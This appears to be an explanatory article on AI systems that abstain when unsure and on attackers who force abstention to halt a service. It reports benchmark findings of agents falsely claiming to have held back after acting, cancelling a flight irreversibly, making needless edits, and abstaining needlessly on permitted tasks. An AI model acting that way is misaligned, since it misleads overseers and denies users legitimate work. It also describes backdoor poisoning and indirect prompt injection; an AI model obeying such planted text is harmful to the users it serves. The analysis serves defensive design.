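# Designing AI systems that abstain when unsure, and how attackers use abstention to halt a service

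## What abstention is and why it can be used to stop a service

An AI system abstains when it withholds its normal output, whether by giving no answer, refusing, stopping, or handing the case to something else. Designers build in abstention because a wrong output often does more harm than a missing one. But an attacker who can make the system unsure can stop it from working without making it produce a wrong output.

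Chemists, for instance, can use software to search for the molecule that matches a substance's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments an instrument breaks the substance into. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) lets such software return no match when its confidence is low. An expert can still examine the withheld match as a weaker candidate. A language model abstains when a user asks "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" and it asks which film the user means, because there is more than one (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, 2026). A driverless car abstains when it waits for a person to decide. Waymo's taxis in San Francisco treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may still ask for a confirmation check before it goes.

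### How a system decides to abstain

The usual method is selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer when its confidence is low. The system computes a confidence score for every input. In a classifier, this is often the probability that the model assigns to its top-ranked label. The system answers if the score is at or above a threshold that the designer sets. Otherwise it abstains, and a fallback takes over. The fallback may be a person, a simpler model or a safe stop.

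Suppose that N inputs arrive, that the system answers A of them, and that E of those answers are wrong. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{A}.$$

A classifier that answers 80 inputs out of 100 and gets 4 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. With a higher threshold it might answer only 60 and get 1 wrong. The risk drops below 2%, and 20 more inputs go to the fallback. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, put the designer's aim both ways round: the least risk at a sufficient coverage, or the most coverage at a tolerable risk. (Chow's rule, the classic way to settle the exchange, weighs the cost of an error against the cost of abstaining.)

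Abstention is only useful to the extent that the uncertainty score tracks error. Inácio and colleagues point out that in forecasting, a wide prediction interval does not always mean a large error, and narrow intervals occur in periods that a model gets systematically wrong. Because the system abstains based on a proxy for error, an attacker can make it abstain by changing only the proxy, even if the system's answer is correct.

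In the second formula, selective risk has no value if the system answers nothing, because A is then zero. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, leaves it undefined in that case and never replaces it with zero. This matters because an attack that drives coverage towards zero also leaves almost no errors to count, so an operator who watches only the error rate will think the system is healthy when nobody can use it.

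### Unsure and unsafe

A system may withhold an answer for reasons other than low confidence. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, distinguishes three reasons to abstain: the query may be ambiguous or unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or the answer may violate human values such as safety and privacy. The survey formalizes this by scoring each consideration between 0 and 1, and the system abstains completely if any score is zero.

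Ambiguous requests and unsafe ones need different remedies. Adding the year to the question about *Casino Royale* resolves the ambiguity. A request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door (another example from Itai and colleagues) is already clear, and the model may well be able to answer it. A safeguard prevents it from doing so, either a tendency to refuse that the model acquired in training or a separate classifier that blocks requests it rates as unsafe. More detail from the user won't necessarily help and may make things worse.

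An attacker who only wants to stop the output can make a harmless input look doubtful, so that the system abstains, or dangerous, so that the safeguard blocks it (a false positive). The difference hardly matters to the attacker, because either one alone leaves a person with a legitimate request without any output.

Itai and colleagues looked for a single internal mechanism behind all three reasons for abstaining in Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights. For each reason, they took 64 pairs of queries that differed in a single slot, so that the model should answer one and abstain on the other, and computed the average difference in its internal activations. They call this difference, scaled to unit length, an abstention direction. For all three reasons, adding the direction in the middle layers made the model abstain on more questions that it should have answered. The directions also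 interfered with one another. For example, when the researchers subtracted the direction for unsafe requests, the model named an invented actress in the role of an invented film character, instead of responding that it did not recognise the character.

The overlap is small, though. The most effective directions had a cosine similarity between 0.09 and 0.19, where 1 would mean they coincided. For two random directions in this model's 2,560-dimensional space, the similarity would typically differ from zero by about 0.02, so the overlap is probably not chance. The experiments covered two small models, and this kind of steering requires access to the weights, which a remote attacker lacks. The reason to treat unsure and unsafe together is therefore that they lead to the same outcome, not that they share a mechanism. Designers have more reason to care about the mechanism, because Itai and colleagues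 warn that an adjustment intended to cut needless abstention may also weaken safety refusals.

### Integrity at the price of availability

OpenSSF's glossary entry *CIA Triad* gives the standard definitions of the three properties that security engineers traditionally require of a system. Confidentiality means that only those with the right to restricted information have access to it. Integrity means protection against improper modification, and availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information". Confidentiality plays little part in what follows. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) explains why integrity and availability are in tension.

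A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no change to an input, up to a stated size, would alter the model's prediction. If the proof succeeds, an attacker can't have altered the prediction with a change within that size. If it fails, the system abstains and the fallback takes over. A failed proof doesn't necessarily indicate an attack, because the certifiers that scale to larger networks also fail on some inputs that are robust.

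Certification protects the integrity of a model's predictions, meaning how well the model performs its task under attack, but only if the system may decline to answer whenever a proof fails. Each time the system declines, the model is unavailable. No attacker can break a sound proof, so an attacker who cannot make the system wrong has good reason to make the proofs fail instead. The same argument applies to systems that abstain below a confidence threshold, though a threshold gives a weaker guarantee of integrity.

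According to Lorenz and colleagues, a fallback only partly restores what abstention takes away. A fallback that always produces some output, such as a simpler model or a set of hand-written rules, keeps the service running but gives worse answers, and so gives up some of the integrity that abstention had protected. A fallback that stops, refuses access or calls in a person keeps the answers good but makes users wait or go without. A model makes a prediction in milliseconds, while a person needs at least seconds, roughly a thousand times as long. This argument assumes that the fallback is worse or scarcer than the model, which holds for almost any abstaining system, because otherwise the designer would use the fallback for everything.

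Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, observe that earlier studies did not penalise a classifier for rejecting an input that an attacker had altered. They re-examined one such defence, CCAT, on images of handwritten digits. It rejected under 2% of clean images and scored well by the accepted measure against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, it would reject some version with changes as small as 0.02, a twentieth of that size. The earlier scoring counted these rejections as successes, even though they let an attacker stop the classifier from reading a digit by making an almost invisible change to the image.

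A denial-of-service attack makes a service unusable for its legitimate users. NIST, the US standards institute, also includes "the delaying of time-critical operations" in its glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)*, and notes that time-critical may mean milliseconds or hours. A human fallback causes this kind of delay when too many cases reach it at once. Waymo reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day, but a spike in their requests for confirmation created a backlog, and the late responses added to existing congestion. InsideEVs, a news site about electric cars, described vehicles that froze while they waited for an answer. The episode was not an attack, so it is evidence that the queue can fail, but not that an outsider could make it fail at will.

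### Who can force abstention

Forced abstention is abstention that an attacker causes on an input the system would otherwise have answered. What an attacker can do depends on what they control. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, classifies attackers partly by their control over queries, outside material that the system reads, training data, and the model itself.

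A requester controls only their own inputs, but making a system abstain on those inputs can deny service to other users if they all share a fallback. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans every submission for malware and sends the doubtful ones to human reviewers. If there are more doubtful submissions than the reviewers can handle, honest developers' updates are delayed.

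Other attackers plant material that a system will encounter while handling someone else's request. This could be an altered road sign that a vehicle passes, or text on a web page that a language model reads for a user, which is called indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which the planted text included a statement that the model was not permitted to use its search tool, or an instruction to begin each sentence with the marker that ends a text, which left the user with an empty reply. These attacks harm the user who made the request, and the attacker needs no account with the service.

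An attacker who poisons training acts long before any request arrives. Lorenz and colleagues describe a direct attack, in which the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the victim, and an indirect one, in which the attacker only slips samples into the victim's training data. In the indirect attack, the samples carry a small visual mark, called the trigger, and random labels. The model can't learn a stable answer for marked inputs, so its confidence on them collapses and the certifier's proofs fail. Tests before deployment miss the problem because the model behaves almost normally on unmarked inputs. The published version, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023), reports that poisoning 1% of the data can send up to 100% of inputs with the trigger to the fallback. Someone still has to deliver the trigger, which in the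 app store the attacker could do by putting it into his own apps or into a code library that many innocent developers use.

The attacker can also be the operator, who controls the whole system and whom most defences assume to be the defender. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about these applicants, then sends them through a burdensome review. The attack, called Mirage, pushes the model's probabilities for the chosen group towards an even spread with a slight tilt to the correct label. With four labels and a tilt of 0.1, the training target is 32.5% for the correct label and 22.5% for each of the others. The model still picks the correct label, so an audit of accuracy finds no problem, but its confidence falls below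 any sensible threshold. An auditor can catch this by comparing confidence with accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right should not have a confidence of only 32.5%. The attack denies service to selected people while keeping it available to everyone else.

### How it differs from a flood of traffic

Ordinary denial-of-service attacks rely on the number of requests or the computation each one requires. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers floods of requests and inputs that require heavy, useless computation. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* covers many otherwise normal requests. In both, the attacker exhausts machines or the budget that pays for them, and adding machines is at least a partial remedy.

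Forced abstention works through the content of inputs, each of which can be of ordinary size and take little compute, as long as it ends up at a scarce fallback. If a reviewer needs three minutes per case, the review capacity, meaning the number of abstained cases that people can decide properly in a given time, is 20 an hour. Twenty well-chosen inputs an hour would fully occupy that reviewer while adding negligible server load. The closest entry in the catalogue is MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, which includes flooding AI agents with actions that require human approval to waste the reviewers' time. Someone still has to send that spam, whereas a planted sign or web page requires no attack traffic because the requests that fail come from legitimate users at their normal rate.

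## Choosing the threshold for abstaining

The threshold determines how many errors reach users and how many cases reach the fallback. If there is no attacker, a designer can set it by comparing the harm an error causes with the effort a review takes.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs $c_e$, that a review costs $c_r$, and that a correct answer costs nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the system's answer is correct. Answering then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_e$, while abstaining costs $c_r$ whatever the input. Answering is no dearer than abstaining when

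$$(1-p)\,c_e \le c_r, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p \ge 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

This is Chow's rule, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) traces to a 1957 paper by Chow. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.90 if a review costs a tenth as much as an error, and 0.95 if it costs a twentieth as much. If the two cost the same, the threshold is zero and the system should never abstain.

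At the other extreme, if sending a case to review carries no penalty, the threshold is 1, and the system should abstain unless it is certain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), a study of language models that check scientific claims, assigns no penalty to abstaining. That is a fair way to express that a false claim does more harm than silence, but a service with a queue of human reviewers couldn't use it to set a threshold.

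When some errors are worse than others, the system should abstain if the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from a review. Suppose a missed disease is as bad as 100 reviews and a false alarm is as bad as 5. The system needs a confidence of at least 0.99 to answer "healthy" but only 0.80 to answer "ill".

The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right and that the confidence score is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten answers with a score of 0.90 are correct. Both assumptions often fail. If an error costs as much as ten reviews and the reviewer gets one case in 50 wrong, counting the reviewer's errors raises the cost of a review by 20% and lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.88. Calibration can fail because neural networks are often overconfident. If only eight in ten answers with a score of 0.90 are correct, a system with that threshold answers those requests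 at twice the expected cost of an error-free review.

### A worked example

Take an invented service that receives 10,000 requests a day and sends every request it abstains on to a human reviewer. An error costs as much as ten reviews. The designer is considering three thresholds:

| Threshold | Abstentions | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Daily cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 92% | 18 | 0.20% | 800 + 180 = 980 |
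| 0.90 | 500 | 95% | 48 | 0.51% | 500 + 480 = 980 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 98% | 98 | 1.00% | 200 + 980 = 1,180 |

Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.90. Lowering it to 0.80 would save 300 reviews but add 50 errors, which are equivalent to 500 reviews. Raising it to 0.95 would add 300 reviews and prevent 30 errors, which offset each other exactly. The designer should still prefer 0.90 to 0.95, because reviewers have limited capacity and would have 300 fewer cases a day.

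The tie suggests that the score is slightly overconfident. The system gets 30 of the 300 requests with scores between 0.90 and 0.95 wrong, or 10%. If the scores were calibrated and spread evenly over that range, it would get about 22 wrong. The service would then make about 40 errors at a threshold of 0.90 instead of 48, at a cost of about 900, and 0.90 would be the single best threshold.

Designers often have to guess how many reviews are as burdensome as one error. In this service, a designer who guesses 10 would set the threshold at 0.90. If the true number is 20, the combined daily burden of errors and reviews at 0.90 equals 1,460 reviews, compared with 1,160 at 0.95, the best of the three thresholds. If the true number is 5, the burden at 0.90 equals 740 reviews, compared with 690 at 0.80, which is then the best. Guessing half the true number therefore adds about 26% to the burden, and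 guessing twice the true number adds about 7%.

### Fixing the error rate or the coverage instead

Some costs have no common unit. A hospital can't easily say how many minutes of a radiologist's time equal one missed tumour. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, analyse two formulations that avoid the comparison:

- **Most coverage at a fixed risk.** The designer sets the highest tolerable selective risk and looks for the threshold that answers the most inputs. This suits a service that has promised a certain error rate, for example in a contract.
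- **Least risk at a fixed coverage.** The designer sets the lowest acceptable coverage and looks for the threshold with the fewest errors. This suits a service whose fallback can take only so many cases.

If the invented service has reviewers for 500 cases a day, it needs a coverage of at least 95%, and 0.90 is the strictest of the three thresholds it can use. If it has promised an error rate of at most 1%, a threshold of 0.80 is just strict enough. If it has promised at most 0.5%, a threshold of 0.90 narrowly misses the target, since 48 errors in 9,500 answers is 0.505%. The service would then need the strictest threshold and reviewers for 800 cases a day.

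Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of system, which picks the answer with the lowest expected cost and gives it if that cost is below a threshold. The formulations differ only in how they fix the threshold. (For inputs exactly at the threshold, the system may have to answer some at random to hit a target precisely. This only matters if many inputs share a score.)

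A service that tolerates 1% errors can set its confidence threshold below 0.99. At a threshold of 0.80, the invented service answers some requests that have a one-in-five chance of being wrong, but its overall error rate is 1% because most requests score far higher.

The formulations also differ in what they require of the score. To use a cost ratio in Chow's rule, the designer needs calibrated scores. To hit a fixed coverage or risk, the designer can read the threshold off past data, and the score only has to rank inputs by how likely the model is to answer them correctly. Rabanser points out that the usual recalibration rescales the scores without changing their order. It can therefore correct a threshold that came from Chow's rule, but it can't fix a score that ranks inputs badly.

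### Setting the threshold on held-out data

In practice, the designer runs the finished model on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training, and picks the threshold from the scores. For a target coverage this doesn't even require knowing the right answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, sort the held-out scores and, for a coverage of 95%, put the threshold at the 5th percentile. With $n$ held-out examples, the true coverage lies within

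$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the target with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 1.4 percentage points. A service that aims for 500 abstentions a day should therefore be ready for anything from about 360 to 640.

The threshold should not be set on training data, because a model is more confident on examples it has already learned. Geifman and El-Yaniv set thresholds on the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using the probability of the top label as the score. When they chose a threshold so that the model would answer for 95% of images, it answered for only 82.3% of new ones. The same mistake in the invented service would send about 1,770 requests a day to reviewers who expect 500, even without an attack.

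A target for risk does require right answers, and a wider margin. According to *When should we trust the annotation?*, the study of software that identifies molecules, a threshold that just meets the target on held-out data can miss it on new data, because the held-out error count is partly luck. Suppose 10,000 held-out requests gave the figures in the middle row of the table, with 48 errors in 9,500 answers. The designer could then be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 0.64%. The study uses an algorithm that computes an upper bound of this kind for each threshold it tries, made stricter to allow for trying several. The algorithm then keeps the threshold with the most coverage among those whose bound is below the target.

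However, choosing a good threshold can't make up for a poor model. In that study, the best-ranked molecule was correct for only 13% of the spectra, so the algorithm could guarantee a tolerable error rate on just a small part of the data. When the software returned a list of 20 candidates and the designer allowed half of the lists to omit the right molecule, it could answer for up to 87% of the spectra.

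### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, with one point for each possible threshold. At the right-hand end, the system answers everything, and the risk is the model's ordinary error rate. Raising the threshold moves the system left along the curve. The risk then falls if the score is useful and stays flat if the score is no better than chance.

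The slope is the useful part for a designer. Geifman and El-Yaniv report these points for a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10:

| Coverage | 100% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 6.79% | 4.55% | 2.89% | 1.78% | 1.05% | 0.63% | 0.42% |

Per 10,000 images, the first step to the left withholds 500 answers and removes about 247 errors, so roughly half of the withheld answers were wrong. The step from 85% to 80% removes 67 errors, or 13% of the answers it withholds, and the step from 80% to 75% removes 37, or 7%. If one error is as bad as ten reviews, a step is worth taking as long as more than 10% of the withheld answers are wrong, so the designer should stop at about 80% coverage. The same ratio gave 95% coverage in the invented service, whose model is more accurate.

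A designer can also try to lower the whole risk-coverage curve. When Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network to classify and abstain at the same time, its risk at 80% coverage was 0.86% instead of 1.05%. The choice of score can matter much more. *When should we trust the annotation?* rates scores on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. Confidence in the top-ranked molecule was rated 0.37, while confidence in the molecule's substructures was rated 0.92, hardly better than random, because it measured uncertainty about something other than whether the answer was right.

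Abstaining on the least confident answers doesn't always reduce the error rate on the rest. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six language models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. All six had a higher error rate when they answered only the most confident 80% of the questions than when they answered all of them. For GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 51.5% to 56.0%. They conclude that abstaining sharply reduces error, but on PubMedQA the gains came only at lower coverage. A designer who could abstain on only one question in five would have done better not to abstain at all. On the other test set, SciFact, the same approach did help at 80% coverage, cutting the error rate from about 60% to 51%.

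### How well current models judge when not to act

Many systems built on language models have no numerical threshold, and the model decides whether to go ahead. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair consists of a task the agent should carry out and a version with a single detail of the instruction, the environment or the tools changed, so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, in the changed version, a file's metadata might date it to 2024 while the registry dates it to 2025.

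An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random averages at most 25%. To score a task, Liu and colleagues checked the log for actions that change something, such as sending an email, and had another language model judge whether the final reply was a refusal. Stopping without explanation did not count as abstaining.

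The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. Claude Opus 4.7 almost tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 59.4%, but was far more cautious. It passed 79.0% of the tasks that called for abstention and 76.5% of those that called for action, while Gemini passed 65.4% and 90.5%. The two models in effect have different thresholds for abstaining, although an agent can also fail a task that calls for action by botching it rather than by abstaining needlessly.

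Under Chow's rule, a system should abstain more readily when a mistake would do more harm, but the agents refused 63% of the tasks that would change something and 62% of those that only asked for information. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent acted first and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A threshold applied only to the final reply would come too late in such cases, so the system has to check before each irreversible step.

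The newest models in the test date from spring 2026. Later ones may be better at abstaining, but progress on tasks doesn't guarantee that. Between generations, the Claude models improved at abstaining by 13 points and the Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

Instructions can make a model abstain more often without making it better at judging when to abstain. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases. When the prompt told them to reproduce the bug first and to abstain if there was nothing to fix, the share of cases that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rightly left alone rose from 65.0% to 80.5%. On 150 bugs with a faulty fix, where the agent should have acted, the same prompt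 raised its needless abstention from 70.7% to 81.3%. The prompt increased both correct and needless abstention, much as a higher threshold would have done.

Question-answering tests also find both needless abstention and failure to abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, the rate of needless abstention ranged from 0% to 63% across models. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, so the rates mostly reflect each model's general tendency to abstain rather than whether it noticed that the answer was missing. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information.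 Some noted in their reasoning that information was missing but answered anyway.

One remedy is to tell the model what the threshold is. Kalai and colleagues proposed a prompt that states a scoring rule, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and $t$ for abstaining. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$, which is Chow's rule in terms of rewards. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more, but their abstention rate fell by less than one percentage point. Changing the prompt's wording had a much larger effect. At $t = 0.75$, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate from 20% to 91%.

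Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as $t$ rose, but when $t$ was 0.75 or 0.9 they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

Applying the threshold in ordinary code outside the model is safer. Moon did this by asking each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct, and converting the probability it gave to "yes" into a calibrated score. Coverage then can't rise as the threshold rises. But at a threshold of 0.75, a score that Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions did worse on another set than offering the model the words "I abstain", so the held-out data has to resemble what the system will face.

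Even a well-calibrated score for whether an answer is wrong can miss questions that have no answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) treats the chance of a wrong answer and the chance that the question has no answer as separate quantities. In five small and mid-sized models, detecting unanswerable questions required a different signal from detecting wrong answers. A system that has to catch both therefore needs two scores, each with its own threshold, which gives an attacker two ways to force an abstention.

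### Why ordinary coverage does not predict coverage under attack

Coverage is an average over inputs that nobody picked to lower it. The bounds in Geifman and El-Yaniv and in *When should we trust the annotation?* hold only if the system's future inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones, and an attacker deliberately breaks that condition. If someone sends the invented service 500 extra requests a day, all built to score below 0.90, daily abstentions double to 1,000. The service still answers 95% of its ordinary requests, and its error rate stays at 0.51%. Rabanser warns that overall figures can also stay good when the operator is the attacker.

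Coverage measured on clean inputs doesn't limit how often an attacker can make the system abstain, because a risk-coverage curve depends on the inputs' scores and not on how easily someone can change them. Two classifiers can have identical curves even if a barely visible change pushes every input below the threshold in one and none in the other. The digit classifier that Chen and colleagues re-examined, for example, had high coverage on clean images but almost none once an attacker could make tiny changes.

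Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 prevents 80 errors a day, but it also makes it much easier for an attacker to force the service to abstain. A request that scores 0.97 has to lose more than 0.17 before the service abstains at a threshold of 0.80, but only a little over 0.02 at 0.95. How much easier the attack becomes depends on how far a given change to the input can move the score. Ordinary data can't show this, so a tester has to search for the changes that lower the score most.

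## Planning what happens after the system abstains

The designer has to choose in advance how the system responds to a request that scores below the threshold. Depending on that fallback, an abstention forced by an attacker can give one user a slightly worse answer or delay everyone.

### Four kinds of fallback

The simplest fallback is to do nothing. Chemistry software does this when it returns no match, which leaves the chemist no worse off than without the software. But the effect of doing nothing depends on the system. A spam filter that takes no action delivers the message, while users can't get in if a login system does nothing.

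A system that abstains partway through a task may have to stop safely. A self-driving car keeps rolling if its software stops producing output, so it has to brake or pull over, which requires working sensors and somewhere to stop. An agent halfway through rebooking a flight has to leave the traveller with a valid ticket. The designer has to build and test the safe stop as a separate function.

When the system abstains, a simpler model or a set of rules can still answer at machine speed. Lorenz and colleagues note that, at the extreme, this fallback could give the same answer every time. No attacker can influence such an answer because it ignores the input, but for the same reason it has little or no use. A simpler model only helps if whatever made the first model unsure doesn't also mislead the second.

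The last option is to ask a person, either the system's own user or a reviewer shared by all users. Lorenz and colleagues describe a car that asks its driver to take over when it can't reliably read a road sign. Each car has its own driver, so a thousand cars can ask for help at once, but a shared review team doesn't grow when more systems abstain. Each forced abstention therefore takes the team's time away from other people's cases.

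### What happens when an attacker controls the abstention rate

Lorenz and colleagues express the two kinds of loss in two formulas. Let $a$ be the abstention rate, $u$ the average usefulness of an answer, and $c$ the average cost of producing one. Then

$$u_{\text{total}} = (1-a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}.$$

The model's cost appears in full in the second formula because the model always runs first.

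The first formula suits a fallback that is worse than the model but always available. Suppose the invented service used a simpler model as its fallback, and that model is right 90% of the time. The main model is right on 99.5% of the requests it answers. At an abstention rate of 5%, the service as a whole is right about 99% of the time. If an attacker raises the rate to 50%, accuracy falls to about 95%. At 100%, it falls to 90%, which is the lowest an attacker can push it by forcing abstentions.

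The formula treats both averages as fixed, which is only roughly true. Normally the fallback receives the hardest requests, but forced abstentions also send it easy ones, and it may do better on those. An attacker who can only submit their own requests gets worse answers to those requests, while honest users still see an abstention rate of 5%. To harm other users through this kind of fallback, an attacker has to affect those users' inputs, for example with a planted sign or web page.

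The second formula suits a fallback that is as good as the model but expensive. If a person costs 1,000 times as much per request as the model, which is roughly the ratio of their speeds, then at an abstention rate of 5% the average request costs as much as 51 model runs. If an attacker raises the rate to 100%, each request costs as much as 1,001 runs, about 20 times as much as before. The increase is larger for systems that normally abstain less. For a system that normally abstains on 1% of requests, the same attack raises costs about 90-fold.

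Lorenz and colleagues produced such an increase in a network that reads handwritten digits. In the direct attack, where the attacker trains the model, the trigger raised the share of failed proofs from 2.8% to 85.4% for proofs covering changes of up to 0.02 per pixel. If a person had to read every digit without a proof, the average human work per image with the trigger would rise about 30-fold.

If the fallback runs on machines, such as a slower but more precise certifier, the operator can buy more computing power. Human reviewers are harder to add at short notice. The cost formula gives the cost of the extra reviews, but it assumes that someone is free to do them.

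### How few forced abstentions fill the queue

Suppose the invented service has four reviewers who each take three minutes per case. Each can decide 160 cases in an eight-hour day, so together they can decide 640. At a threshold of 0.90, the service sends them 500 cases a day. An attacker can use up the remaining capacity by forcing 140 more abstentions a day. Sending those requests would increase traffic by only 1.4%, which an operator watching for floods would probably miss.

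If an attacker forces 200 abstentions a day, reviewers receive 700 cases a day and the backlog grows by 60 a day. After ten working days, 600 cases are waiting, which is nearly a full day's work for the whole team. If the attack then stops, the reviewers need more than four days to catch up, because they can clear only 140 old cases a day on top of the new ones.

The reviewers may have room for fewer than 140 extra cases, because the estimate of 500 reviews a day comes from 10,000 held-out examples. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size, about 0.4 percentage points, could take up 40 of the 140 spare reviews. At a threshold of 0.95, the service would send 800 cases and overload the reviewers without any attack, while at 0.80 it would have room for 440 forced abstentions. Chow's rule doesn't account for this difference because it assigns the same cost to every review, even those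 beyond the reviewers' daily limit of 640.

Delays grow well before the reviewers are fully busy, because cases arrive unevenly and reviewers can't work ahead during quiet periods. They can clear a burst only with their spare capacity. With 500 cases a day, they can handle 17.5 extra cases an hour and clear a burst of 35 in two hours. With 600 cases a day, they can handle only five extra an hour, so the same burst takes seven hours.

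Erlang's formula, the standard one for a queue with several servers, gives the average wait if cases arrive at random during working hours and review times vary widely around three minutes:

| Forced abstentions a day | Cases a day | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 78% | 2 minutes |
| 60 | 560 | 88% | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 600 | 94% | 10 minutes |
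| 130 | 630 | 98% | 46 minutes |

These are long-run averages, and the queue would take weeks to reach the last one. An attacker can cause delays sooner by sending cases in a burst. If 140 forced abstentions arrive when the reviewers start work, the next legitimate case waits an hour and three-quarters, and the team needs the whole day to clear the extra cases.

Whether such a wait amounts to a denial of service depends on the task. A loan applicant won't notice a ten-minute delay, but a car that waits ten minutes at a junction blocks the road, as happened on a smaller scale during Waymo's backlog in San Francisco.

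### Reviewers who get tired

The capacity sum assumes that a reviewer's last decision of the day is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose decisions get worse. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deploying software or deleting files, and most were deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A guard that combined fixed rules with a language model scored each action's risk and escalated those above a threshold to the reviewer.

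In the simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first $C$ cases. After that, the chance of catching one drops by two percentage points per case until it reaches 20%:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of cases reviewed so far. If $C$ is 25, the reviewer reaches the bottom at the 65th case.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalates it or because the tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions reduces the guard's misses but increases the reviewer's. Turan tried different thresholds and found the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

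| Cases before the reviewer tires | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When Turan scored the same guard as if the reviewer were always right, and penalized a missed action of the worst kind 50 times as heavily as a needless escalation, escalating almost everything scored best. The case for escalating less therefore depends entirely on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. A gentler decline could move the best rate up to 100%. The curve also leaves out rest breaks and mistakes by fresh reviewers, so designers shouldn't copy the 64% to 72% range. In the same simulation, large numbers of harmless cases made it easier for a dangerous one to get past the reviewer.

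There is some evidence that real reviewers get worse as they handle more requests. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention. Hyrax, a website that covered the change, gives stronger evidence from test results it attributes to Anthropic. Human testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

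If those second-hand figures are right, Turan's curve has the right direction but starts far too high. They also cast doubt on asking a person at all in this setting. Hyrax reports that the testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while an automated classifier blocked 937. Falling back to people would then be slower and less safe than using the classifier. The testers were approving prompts during a coding session, though, and trained reviewers with a queue of doubtful cases may do much better.

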